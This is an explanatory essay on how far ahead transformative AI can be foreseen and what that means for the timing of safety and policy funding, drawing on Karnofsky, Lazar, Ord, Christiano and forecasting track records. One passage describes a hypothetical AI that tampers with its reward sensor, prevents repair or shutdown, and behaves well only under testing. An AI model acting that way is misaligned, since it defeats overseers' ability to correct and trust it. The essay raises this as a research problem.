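# How far ahead transformative AI can be foreseen, and what that means for acting now

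## What is a foresight horizon, and why does it matter for AI?

A foresight horizon is the distance into the future beyond which present knowledge no longer improves forecasts or plans. For artificial intelligence (AI), it affects whether a foundation or government department should fund work on safety and policy this year or keep the money and decide in ten years. Funding the work now makes sense if people already know enough about future AI systems to do something useful about them. But if the systems that eventually matter have little in common with today's, and the companies and laws around them have also changed, a researcher who starts now may spend those ten years on the wrong problem.

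Holden Karnofsky faced this choice in 2016 at the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He had long thought the risks of advanced AI were important and neglected, but held back because he doubted that anyone could do much about them so early. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he recalled giving weight to the argument that AI methods would change so much before powerful AI arrived that technical work done in 2016 would probably be irrelevant. He changed his mind partly because he came to see a real chance of such AI within twenty years, which would make the argument much weaker. Conversations about open technical problems also persuaded him that some of them were worth working on however long the wait. He committed a large share of senior staff time and planned a formal review after about a year. He added that AI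 would still have been a focus area, but with a lower priority, if he had thought the chance of arrival within twenty years was negligible.

Officials face a shorter-range version of the same problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society open to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

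### Transformative AI and AI timelines

The AI at issue in these decisions is not the chatbot or the image generator as such. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term *transformative AI* for AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that wording leaves much to judgement, he added a more detailed test, which an AI system could pass in any of several ways:

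- It could do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- It could itself be the core of the technology that drives the transition, as with very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons.

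Transformative AI is a looser term than *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can, or *superintelligence*, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. An AI system that could only read scientific papers, propose hypotheses and design experiments might speed up research enough to count as transformative, even if it lacked many ordinary human abilities.

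A person's *AI timelines* are their probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive, such as how likely they think it is by 2030 or 2040. In May 2016, Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance of arrival within twenty years. He considered that figure moderately robust and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would not push the probability below 1%. In the same essay, he said that estimating the likelihood might be "an entirely futile exercise". These positions are largely compatible, because he had no means of naming a year but needed only a lower bound on the probability to make his funding decision.

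Most timelines give some probability to both a *soon scenario*, in which transformative AI arrives early, and a *later scenario*, in which it arrives late. Writers draw the line between the two at different dates. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares cases in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. These dates do not translate directly into Karnofsky's terms, because full automation of AI research is a milestone on the way to transformative AI.

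### Date, form and effect

Foreseeing transformative AI can mean predicting when it will arrive, what form it will take (how it works, who builds it, and what institutions surround it), or how an action taken now will affect the outcome. We can know one of these without knowing the others.

It is easier to estimate when computers will reach a given processing power than what form AI will take once they do. When Karnofsky reviewed the evidence in 2016, several people had extrapolated hardware trends to estimate when affordable computers would match the processing power of a human brain. The trends suggested that perhaps they already had, and that if not, there was a reasonable chance they would within twenty years. This estimate was of very limited use in forecasting what AI systems would be able to do, because processing power alone does not determine which programs people will write.

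The reverse also happens. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the philosopher Seth Lazar discusses language model agents, systems in which a language model carries out complex tasks without direct human supervision. These agents might stall for years because they are too unreliable for real work, reach the level of a competent computer user, or surpass human ability altogether. Lazar thinks almost any assignment of probabilities to these futures is defensible. But because each future extends existing technology, an analyst can work out much about its consequences without knowing which will come, or when.

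Effects can surprise people even when the technology is in daily use. Lazar recalls that Cass Sunstein in 2001 and Eli Pariser in 2011 predicted that the internet and recommendation algorithms would confine people to echo chambers and "filter bubbles" where they met only views like their own. The reality turned out to be much more complicated. Critics also expected finely targeted advertising to give technology companies control over people's behaviour, but research has since found modest effects, if any. A legislator who had restricted such advertising to protect voters from manipulation would have overestimated what the restriction achieved, despite knowing exactly what they were regulating.

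Lazar also describes a more encouraging case. Researchers warned that careless use of machine learning in decisions about people would discriminate against disadvantaged minorities. They proposed remedies and argued against using systems that no remedy could fix. Lazar credits them with reducing the harm. He does not estimate what would have happened without the warnings, but his claim is plausible because the researchers could examine the flaw in existing models and match a particular remedy to it.

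### Three senses of the horizon

The foresight horizon accordingly has a different meaning for dates, for forms and for effects.

The foresight horizon for dates is the point at which forecasting skill falls to zero. *Forecasting skill* is how much more accurate a forecast is than a simple reference forecast, such as the base rate (how often similar events have happened in the past). *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* (2015) gives a way to find this horizon. The forecaster chooses a measure of forecast quality and a threshold below which forecasts are not good enough to use. The horizon is the time at which average forecast quality drops below that threshold. If the threshold is the accuracy of the base rate, the horizon is the point at which an expert's knowledge no longer makes forecasts more accurate than the base rate.

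The paper traces the idea to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. Weather forecasting also shows that a foresight horizon can move. Over recent decades, forecasters have extended theirs with faster computers and better methods, such as ensemble forecasting, which combines many runs of a model.

The threshold depends on what the forecast is for. "At least 10% within twenty years" was precise enough for Karnofsky's grant-making, but an official who must have a testing laboratory ready before transformative AI arrives needs a much narrower range. The official would therefore find the horizon closer than Karnofsky did, given the same evidence. The definition is also harder to apply to AI than to weather, because it relies on an average over many forecasts. Weather forecasts can be checked every day, but transformative AI will arrive once, if at all, so anyone measuring forecasting skill has to use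 forecasts of other things as a stand-in.

The horizon for forms lies where present concepts and institutions stop fitting. The closest published definition is Lazar's *technological horizon*, the boundary around the possible worlds that people can make reasonable sense of from present knowledge of AI and from today's society, politics and economy. He holds that both constraints matter. An analyst who doesn't start from present society has to imagine a whole new social order and work out how AI would affect it, on top of forecasting what the AI can do. If the analysis isn't tied to present AI either, the possibilities multiply and few rules remain for choosing among them. Nobody can steer a purely hypothetical system short of shutting down all AI research, whereas researchers can study and alter the forerunners of a system that plausibly extends today's.

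Within this boundary, Lazar recommends conditional analysis. He asks what hazards and opportunities would arise under present institutions if extensions of today's systems acquired certain abilities. For instance, language model agents would enter an economy in which large platform companies already hold considerable power over their users. Agents that extend the reach of whoever controls them would tend to concentrate that power further. Lazar presents this as one tendency among others and does not claim to know the overall outcome.

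Familiar moral and political ideas work less well beyond the foresight horizon. Much of moral and political theory assumes that persons have roughly equal capacities and depend on one another. Software agents that could copy, merge or divide themselves would break that assumption, and even a rule as simple as one vote per person would be hard to apply to them.

Lazar's horizon is a limit on which worlds people can understand. It can be expressed in years only with an assumption about how fast AI and institutions change. After thirty years of little change, the world might still be well inside the horizon, while a new way of building AI or a political upheaval could put the next decade outside it. Lazar suspects that transformative AI falls within the horizon. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, had earlier written about foresight of threats in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential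 risk* (2014). He uses *nearsightedness* to mean that the further off a threat is, the less clearly we can see its form, likelihood and remedies.

Lazar and Karnofsky define transformative AI differently, which could cause confusion. Lazar counts AI as transformative only if it rapidly changes more or less every sector of society and has unprecedented abilities that are hard to anticipate in detail, so some of the difficulty of foresight is part of his definition. Karnofsky's definition concerns only the size of the effect and leaves open how foreseeable transformative AI is.

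For effects, the horizon is the point beyond which nobody can tell whether an action will help, do harm or make no difference. It can be very close. Karnofsky warned in 2016 that it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good in this field. For example, publicity about the risks of AI could lead to inaccurate media coverage, which could prompt premature or counterproductive regulation. The uncertainty here is about how journalists and legislators will react within a few years, not about distant technology. The effects of other actions depend less on such details. Karnofsky expected support for a growing field of researchers to be useful later even if their first projects proved inessential, and a funder can expect this without knowing what the final technology will look like.

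### Terms for the timing of work

A funder who has some idea of these limits still has to decide when to spend. *Leverage* is the good an effort does if a particular scenario happens, regardless of how likely that scenario is. Forethought separates leverage from likelihood because people easily confuse them. Suppose a programme would do ten units of good if transformative AI arrives soon and four if it arrives later, and the funder gives these scenarios probabilities of 20% and 60%, with the remaining 20% on no transformative AI. Leverage is higher in the early scenario, but the later one contributes more to the expected good, 2.4 units compared with 2.

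*Lead time* is how long a piece of work takes to have an effect. Forethought's examples of work with long lead times include outreach to school pupils and support for candidates for junior political office, both of which are worth much more if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 or 2045 than in 2027. Waiting to start delays the effect further, so a programme with an eight-year lead time that begins in 2036 has its first effect in 2044.

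*Option value* is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Lazar applies the idea beyond the technological horizon, where the best strategy may well be to get better evidence before deciding, because that evidence will make most of the earlier speculation redundant. Waiting helps only if the evidence arrives while the choice is still open.

An *intelligence explosion* would change the timing of all this. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the term for an acceleration in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors, so that years of advances take months or less. They calculate that, once AI research is fully automated, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so that a year's progress at the present pace would take about five weeks. The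 calculation assumes that returns to research stay near their historical level and that no other bottleneck appears, but shortages of computing power or data could slow the process. They call the evidence preliminary.

At that speed, a decade of progress at today's pace would take about a year, and a foresight horizon that had seemed far off could arrive within one budget cycle. Ordinary policymaking could not keep up, which is why Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence about benefits and risks comes in.

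## Why might transformative AI be easier to foresee if it comes soon?

Anyone planning for transformative AI starts from what they know about today's AI systems, companies and laws. Much of that knowledge will still apply if transformative AI arrives in two years, but perhaps very little if it takes forty. Several writers have built on this difference to argue about which work is worth doing now. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

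1. The sooner transformative AI arrives, the more its design will resemble that of present AI systems.
2. The sooner it arrives, the more the companies, governments and laws around it will resemble present ones.
3. Safety and policy work does more good when it fits the AI system and the institutions that people actually face.
4. So specific work done now does the most good in soon scenarios.

Specific work depends on details of the technology or the institutions. For example, a method for detecting deception in language models relies on how those models produce text, and a law that regulates AI companies by how much computing power they use would become pointless if developers could build powerful AI with very little. Saving money or training researchers depends much less on such details, so the argument is no reason to think they do more good if transformative AI comes soon.

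The conclusion is about leverage, not about how likely transformative AI is to come soon, and it holds only if other things are equal. For example, a ten-year research project on language models that began in 2026 might study exactly the right subject for an arrival in 2028 but finish eight years too late.

### Nearsightedness

The premise about fit matters because work on a threat may be misdirected if it starts before the threat is well understood. In his 2014 essay, Ord imagined someone who believes that AI is the greatest risk to humanity's survival and spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might learn afterwards that another risk, or another part of the AI problem, mattered more. Mainstream AI researchers might have done the same work anyway, or policy work might have achieved more than technical work. Nobody could blame her for not knowing the future, but Ord thinks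 she left too much to luck by not waiting until she knew more.

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He gave no calculation, but a few modest discounts can produce a figure that low. Suppose early research has an even chance of addressing the right risk, of taking the right approach, and of achieving something that others would not have achieved anyway. Suppose also that later researchers, with better tools, could do the same work in half the time. Multiplying the four halves leaves one-sixteenth of the value, or about 6%. Some of this loss would remain even with perfect foresight, because better tools would still make later research faster.

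The size of the discount also depends on the length of the wait. In 2014, Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, or by 2050 among leading AI researchers. He therefore had a wait of 25 to 35 years in mind. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he put his median for transformative AI at 2038, about twelve years ahead. The two estimates are for slightly different things, but a discount guessed for a thirty-year wait should shrink for a twelve-year one. If transformative AI arrives in two years, there is hardly any time to do the work better later. Ord's guess does not apply to other kinds of work, such as building a movement, which he gave reasons for doing early.

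### Would the design be familiar?

Karnofsky changed his mind in 2016 about the value of early technical work, though he still found it quite plausible that transformative AI was more than a century away. He judged the work mainly by how useful it would be if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, a high-stakes scenario in which today's methods are less likely to be completely replaced.

His other reason, that some technical problems deserve work however long transformative AI takes, limits the argument. One of his examples concerns reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns to act in whatever way earns the most reward. The AI company DeepMind had built a system that learned to play Atari video games using the score as its reward. A more capable system acting outside a game might discover that it could get the maximum reward by tampering with the sensor that measures it,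 and then stop anyone from repairing the sensor or switching the system off. It might behave well in tests and tamper with the sensor only once it had wider access to the world. This problem could arise in any system that learns from a measured reward, whatever its internal design, so research on it could stay useful if transformative AI comes later, as long as developers still train systems this way.

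In November 2016, Paul Christiano, who researches *alignment* (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), made the premise about design more precise. He used the term *prosaic AGI* for an AGI that could replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new discovery about how intelligence works. Developers would build it with the kinds of learning method they already had and much more computing power. Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10%, and thought it much more likely if powerful AI came soon. If AGI is prosaic, researchers already know roughly what they will have to make safe, so unfamiliarity with the technology is a poor reason to delay that work.

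Christiano also put a limit on how much such ignorance can reduce the value of safety work. Suppose that the right safety method depends on which design developers end up using, and that the most likely design has a probability of *p*. Researchers who work on that design now have a probability *p* of being right, while researchers who knew the design in advance would always be right. Knowing the design can therefore multiply the expected value of their work by at most 1/*p*. If *p* is one in four, that is at most a factor of four. Ignorance of the design could explain all of Ord's factor of ten only if the most likely design had a probability of 10% or less.

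The argument then depends on *p*. Christiano thought there were relatively few plausible large-scale designs, which would keep *p* fairly high. He also thought that someone in 1990, if forced to describe a concrete way to build AGI, could easily have given a probability of 10–20% to the group of methods he called prosaic in 2016. But he made that judgement knowing which methods had done well since 1990, which a forecaster at the time could not have known.

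AI systems can gain new abilities while keeping the same basic design. Lazar points out that one could once plausibly argue for a limit on what language models could achieve, because they used the same amount of computation on every word, easy or hard, and tended to continue a mistaken line of thought instead of going back. Developers then used reinforcement learning to train *reasoning models*, which write out longer working for harder problems and can abandon a bad line of thought. This greatly eased both limits, although reasoning models are still the same basic kind of language model. An analyst who had expected similar designs to have similar abilities would have underestimated them. A future AI system's resemblance to current ones is therefore a better guide to how researchers can study and alter it than to what it will be able to do.

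### Would the institutions be familiar?

Lazar thinks that analysing the ethics of transformative AI in advance is feasible and urgent if the technology grows out of systems that resemble today's in the ways that matter, and if society is still broadly the one we know when it arrives. If neither condition holds, he thinks the analysis is not feasible or urgent.

He answers yes to both, because in April 2025 he saw a real prospect that transformative AI would arrive within a decade. He expects such AI to resemble existing systems at least in the way that R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, resembles GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. He considers large social structures comparatively stable, despite that year's political turmoil. He also thinks the companies now leading AI research will most likely build transformative AI, so people outside them can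 already try to influence its development. These reasons apply to the next decade and give little guidance about a later arrival.

AI methods could also change while the companies and governments involved stay much the same, or the reverse. One of today's leading companies might discover a new way of building AI next year, under the present government and laws. Technical work on language models would then lose much of its value, while policy work aimed at that company would remain mostly useful. Alternatively, today's methods might produce transformative AI in 2045, after a war and a financial crash had changed who builds AI and who regulates it. The technical work would then have kept more of its value than the policy work.

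Ord's 2026 essay for Forethought compares an arrival in 2028 with one in 2035. In 2028 the United States would probably have the same president, and the main companies and technologies would be much the same as today. By 2035 there will have been two more presidential elections. The core technology could also change in nine years. Nine years before Ord wrote, neither large language models nor the transformer, the network design they are based on, existed. By 2035, a financial crash might also have wiped out today's leading AI companies. American export controls might have driven China to build its own strong chip industry, or China might have invaded Taiwan and cut off the West's biggest source of chips. AI might have pushed unemployment into double digits and made the public ready for regulation that legislatures would not consider now. People who had warned of an early arrival might have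 lost their credibility.

Ord offers these as possibilities. He distinguishes systematic, predictable changes from random drift. An analyst can allow for a predictable change, such as growing public concern about AI, in a plan for 2035. Unpredictable changes make the future harder to foresee. If these behaved like diffusion in physics, where many small random steps add up, the typical distance from today's world would grow with the square root of time. The world of 2035 would then be about twice as far from today's as the world of 2028, although it is more than four times as many years away. A single large shock, such as a war over Taiwan, could make this estimate far too low.

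### Why the view gets worse with distance

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that some of the future is unpredictable in principle. He was arguing against *historicism*, the belief that science can predict the course of history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry, he started from the premise that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history. No scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results, so no society can scientifically predict what it will know later, or the parts of its history that depend on that knowledge.

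Popper argued that astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, and that modern society is neither. He also warned against confusing trends with universal laws, because a trend can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. The falling price of computing power is such a trend. Popper accepted that trends are useful in practice, so he could have allowed a forecaster to extend this one for a few years. But extending it for forty years requires explaining why the conditions behind it will last.

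Popper's argument does not by itself show that transformative AI is easier to foresee if it comes soon, because an unexpected discovery could come next month. That conclusion also requires assuming that important discoveries accumulate over a longer wait, which is reasonable in ordinary times. His argument also leaves a good deal of forecasting possible. Nobody can know the content of a future discovery, but a forecaster can still estimate the chance that AI will reach some level of ability by a given date. Karnofsky did only this when he estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. Some philosophers reject Popper's broader case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Hudelson, who argued in 1980 that Popper had not shown that knowable laws of social development are impossible.

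The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who lectured in 1972 on the sources of unpredictability in human affairs, used the invention of the wheel to make a similar point. In his example, someone in the Stone Age predicts that a member of the tribe will invent the wheel within ten years. When the others ask what a wheel is, the forecaster has to describe one, and in doing so invents it. Nobody can predict a radically new idea in detail without already having the idea. According to *The Oddity of God* in Church Life Journal, MacIntyre has also used Einstein's theory of relativity as an example of original thought that nobody could have foretold.

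MacIntyre's wheel argument applies only to new concepts. Someone who has seen a cart can describe a faster cart. By Christiano's definition, prosaic AGI requires no fundamentally new idea about intelligence, so the argument doesn't rule out foreseeing its basic design. The argument does apply if developers need such an idea first, and a longer wait gives them more time to find one.

A person who lacks a concept suffers from *unawareness*, meaning they cannot assign a probability to some possibilities because they have not thought of them. Under ordinary uncertainty, someone can list the possible outcomes and divide the probability among them. A careful planner in 2016 could have set aside 50% for "a design nobody has thought of yet". This would have been a sensible guard against overconfidence, but it would not have helped the planner choose a safety problem to study.

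In a technological revolution, people can also be unaware of what a known invention will lead to. In *Technological revolutions: Ethics and policy in the dark*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2007) described why such a revolution is hard to judge at its start. Its long-term effects are unpredictable, and it can reshape material conditions, culture and perhaps even human nature. The people who live with the results may therefore value different things from the people who planned for them.

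*Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006), an earlier précis on the same theme, notes that agriculture made populations explode, although nutrition and quality of life declined at first. It also cites Gutenberg's printing press, which produced Bibles in the fifteenth century and became a major factor in the Reformation and the scientific revolution. Centuries later, publishers used an improved version to mass-produce *Mein Kampf*. The précis recommends asking how today's methods of assessing technology would have fared at the start of an earlier revolution. An assessor in Gutenberg's workshop could have predicted cheaper books, but would have needed a concept of modern science to predict the scientific revolution.

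### Distance in change and distance in years

These arguments suggest that foresight gets worse because changes accumulate, and that years matter only because they usually bring more change. But the scenarios with the fewest years, which should be the easiest to foresee, could still involve a lot of change. If transformative AI arrived within two years, Ord would bet that a company had recklessly started *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Suppose this made AI progress ten times faster. The nine years of progress between Ord's essay and 2035 would then take about eleven months. AI systems could go through several new designs in that time, and today's safety methods might fit only the earliest. The design of a transformative AI that arrived this way in 2028 could therefore be as hard to foresee as the design of one that arrived in 2035 at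 today's pace.

So the premise about design is wrong as a claim about dates. Transformative AI will resemble today's systems in design if few changes of method come before it arrives. That is often the case in scenarios where it arrives soon, but may not be if automated research drives the progress.

The best reply is that the acceleration would start from AI systems much like today's. A company would have to hand its research over to these systems, and safety researchers could study them first. If the systems were trustworthy, they might help make their successors safe. Work on them now would then have a large effect for the effort involved, even if nobody could foresee the designs that followed. But this assumes that good behaviour in the early systems would carry over to much more capable ones, and no company has yet completed such a handover.

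The premise about institutions is stronger. Very fast AI research would not make elections come sooner, and regulators could not rewrite their rules ten times faster. Policy work that fits today's companies and agencies would probably still fit them when the acceleration began. These institutions might be unable to keep up with it, but officials could at least prepare for that weakness.

How much AI changes before transformative AI arrives also depends on what counts as transformative. One of Ord's examples is AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. That could happen early in an acceleration, while AI designs are still fairly close to today's. Karnofsky's definition sets a higher bar, and several more generations of AI systems might come before one meets it.

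### The arrival and the aftermath

Someone might foresee the arrival of transformative AI quite well and still have little idea what would follow. By definition, it would bring about an enormous transition, and it might greatly speed up the kind of discovery that Popper thought nobody could predict. Lazar compares forecasting a world of unconstrained scientific progress to predicting what would happen if a genie granted someone infinite wishes. Even someone certain of the coming change may not be able to do much with that knowledge. A person in 1750 who knew that industry would transform Britain would still have struggled to find an action that would predictably improve life in 2000.

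An early arrival is itself easier to foresee, but it makes some years harder to foresee. An official writing a pension policy for 2035 would find that year harder to predict if transformative AI arrived in 2028 than if it arrived in 2045. With a 2028 arrival, 2035 would be well into the aftermath, whereas with a 2045 arrival it would still be part of the more familiar world before transformative AI.

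But much safety and policy work is meant for the period when transformative AI arrives. Ord notes that many plans should produce results before then, because transformative AI is likely to disrupt plans that take longer. A planner can study whether developers will be able to control their AI systems, and who will oversee the developers, without knowing how society will work a decade later.

Lazar thinks philosophers can also analyse some of the aftermath, provided they show step by step how AI would change present society. He considers this better justified than just imagining the world ten years on. He would like philosophers to prepare something like standard operating procedures, which people could adapt at short notice once they knew more. In one of his examples, which needs no detailed picture of the aftermath, a company aims to build a safe superintelligence but has not considered how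 the public could keep meaningful democratic control over it. The company is already putting democratic freedoms at risk, because even a safe AI system could take control over people's lives out of their hands.

This works for outcomes that would be bad in almost any future, such as a permanent loss of control over AI. It helps less with choices that depend on how the new society works, such as what legal status to give software agents that can copy themselves. A legislator who settled that question as soon as transformative AI arrived might lock a serious mistake into law.

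### Picturing a scenario and believing it

A scenario in which transformative AI comes soon is easy to picture because it can include real companies, products and politicians. That can make it seem more likely than it is. *AI 2027*, an early-arrival scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, is an example. Ord says that it was meant as an important illustration, but that many media outlets reported it as a sharp prediction. He expects some people to dismiss Kokotajlo and his co-authors if 2027 passes without the events they described.

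Kokotajlo's own timelines, as Ord reports them in Forethought's essay, are much less definite. They are for AI that can match or beat the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely single year for such AI to arrive, but gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10% chance that it will take more than 25 years. So even a leading advocate of short timelines thinks such AI probably won't arrive within the period he can describe in most detail. Ord's own distribution is broader, with about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years.

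A clear picture of how transformative AI could arrive soon can sometimes justify thinking that it will. If researchers can list everything that still stands between today's AI systems and transformative AI, and the list is short, they have a reason to expect it sooner, provided they have evidence that the list is complete. A vivid story with the same steps but no such evidence should not change anyone's timelines.

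The argument about foresight holds even if transformative AI is unlikely to come soon, because its conclusion is about leverage. But a funder choosing between projects also needs to consider likelihood. Suppose the funder thinks there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years and a four-in-five chance that it arrives later. A project then gets most of its expected value from the soon scenario only if it would do more than four times as much good there. That is plausible for a safety tool that works only on today's language models, but much less so for a programme that trains researchers, whose skills could remain useful in either scenario.

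## How far ahead have forecasters seen in other fields?

The case for concentrating on scenarios in which transformative AI arrives soon assumes that forecasting gets worse the further ahead people look. In other fields, enough forecasts have reached their target dates for researchers to check how quickly it gets worse. Anyone can build a good record by predicting the obvious, so researchers measure forecasting skill instead of just counting correct forecasts.

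They usually start with the *Brier score*, the square of the gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Always answering 50% earns 0.25 every time. The *skill score* compares a forecaster's average Brier score with that of a reference forecast:

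skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ reference forecast's Brier score)

Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1. Forecasts that only match the reference have a skill of 0, and worse ones have negative skill.

Suppose one of five countries changes its borders within ten years. A reference forecast that gives each country the base rate of 20% has an average Brier score of 0.16. A forecaster who gives 60% to the right country and 10% to each of the others scores 0.04, a skill of 0.75. If the 60% goes to a wrong country and the right one gets 10%, the score is 0.24 and the skill is −0.5, which is worse than using the base rate.

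Researchers can score forecasts of events five, ten and twenty-five years away to see how skill changes as forecasters look further ahead. The foresight horizon is the point at which skill reaches zero.

### Weather

Weather forecasters can estimate from theory how far ahead they can predict. Nobody can measure the current state of the atmosphere exactly, so every forecast starts with a small error, which then grows. Suppose the error doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown a hundredfold and is about as large as the difference between two ordinary days in the same season. That takes between six and seven doublings, or about thirteen days. These figures are illustrative, but meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day weather at roughly two weeks.

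In this example, halving the starting error would extend the forecast by only two days. Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that in the real atmosphere, each further halving would add less time than the one before. Errors in small features of the atmosphere grow faster than errors in large weather systems, so finer measurements would not extend the horizon indefinitely.

A forecaster in London can safely say that next January will be colder than next July, but this shows no skill, because the reference forecast already includes the seasons. The two-week limit applies to how far ahead a forecaster can improve on that reference.

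Meteorologists can calculate how far ahead the weather can be forecast because they have equations for the atmosphere. They can run a model twice from slightly different starting points and see how quickly the results diverge. Politics and technology have no such equations, so researchers have to estimate the limit from forecasters' track records.

### World politics

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected the best-known record of this kind for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Each expert made forecasts about four countries, two within their specialism and two outside it, on an average of seventeen outcomes. They gave probabilities to a fixed set of answers, such as a country's economic growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same over five years.

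People sometimes cite the book as evidence that the accuracy of expert forecasts declines towards chance after five years. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), a review for Open Philanthropy, found a smaller decline than Muehlhauser had expected from this claim. Short-term forecasts looked one or two years ahead, and long-term ones mostly three to five. The experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points for short-term forecasts and 16 for long-term ones. Their forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes in the short term and 13% in the long term. Non-experts did equally well on the long-term forecasts. The experts' main weakness was therefore that they could predict little even a year or two ahead.

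The horizon also depends on who is forecasting. Most questions in Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project were about events one to six months away. Open Philanthropy's review includes unpublished results on roughly how often the forecasts were on the right side of 50%. About a year before a question closed, ordinary participants did no better than chance. The best participants, called *superforecasters*, did much better than chance at that distance, and about as well as they did four months before closing.

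Tetlock had also put some longer-range questions to 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the results in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about changes to national borders, including secessions.

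The table shows the Brier scores that Tetlock and colleagues published and the skill scores calculated from them. The reference forecast gives every country the same probability, equal to the actual frequency of change over the period.

| Subject | Years ahead | Base-rate Brier score | Specialists' Brier score | Others' Brier score | Specialists' skill | Others' skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
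| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The skill scores are rough, because the published Brier scores have only two decimal places. The first row means very little, since only one of the 42 five-year nuclear questions ended in a change. Over 25 years, the specialists still had considerable skill on nuclear weapons. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not, so their horizon on this subject was more than 25 years.

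Forecasters' skill at predicting border changes fell sharply between 10-year and 25-year forecasts. If it kept falling at the same rate, it would reach zero at about 33 years. But this estimate is based on only nine border changes, and rounding alone could move it by five years or more in either direction.

The choice of reference forecast also affects the result. This one used the actual base rate for the next 25 years, which nobody in 1997 could have known, so it had an unfair advantage. But it gave Sweden and Pakistan the same probability, which made it easy to beat for anyone who followed the news. Comparing the specialists with the other participants, who were well-educated generalists, is a better test of specialist knowledge. Over 25 years, the specialists' skill relative to the generalists was about 0.4 on nuclear weapons and zero on borders.

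Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialists did better on nuclear weapons because scientists understand how to build a bomb much better than they understand what causes borders to change. One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

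These results show that skill at forecasting 25 years ahead is possible, but not that it is common. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects with known causes to give forecasters a chance, and participants spent only about a minute on each country. When the researchers extended their curves to 50 and 100 years, the nuclear specialists' projected error stayed below that of someone who always answers 50%, but for rare events this is much easier than beating the base rate.

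### Technology

Some long-range forecasts of technology have done well too. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examined 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of about 2020. The forecasts came from five sources, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world, at least as a system that had passed its tests.

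The forecasts scored an average of 0.76 out of 1. Those about sensing, communications, command and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, protection and vehicles. Kott and Perconti compare this with a 2002 study by Richard Albright of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of the 1967 forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with fewer than about half of those in other fields. Albright argued that computing was easier to forecast because it was already following steady trends in capability and cost by 1967.

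However, 0.76 is not a skill score, because there was no reference forecast to compare it with. Some of the technologies were not very speculative. Tilt-rotor aircraft, for example, had already flown when the forecasters wrote. An army can also help to make a forecast come true by paying for the technology. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats, so they treated a technology that a forecaster had only called possible as a firm prediction. They also did not count important technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict, so these misses did not lower the score. They consider this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study.

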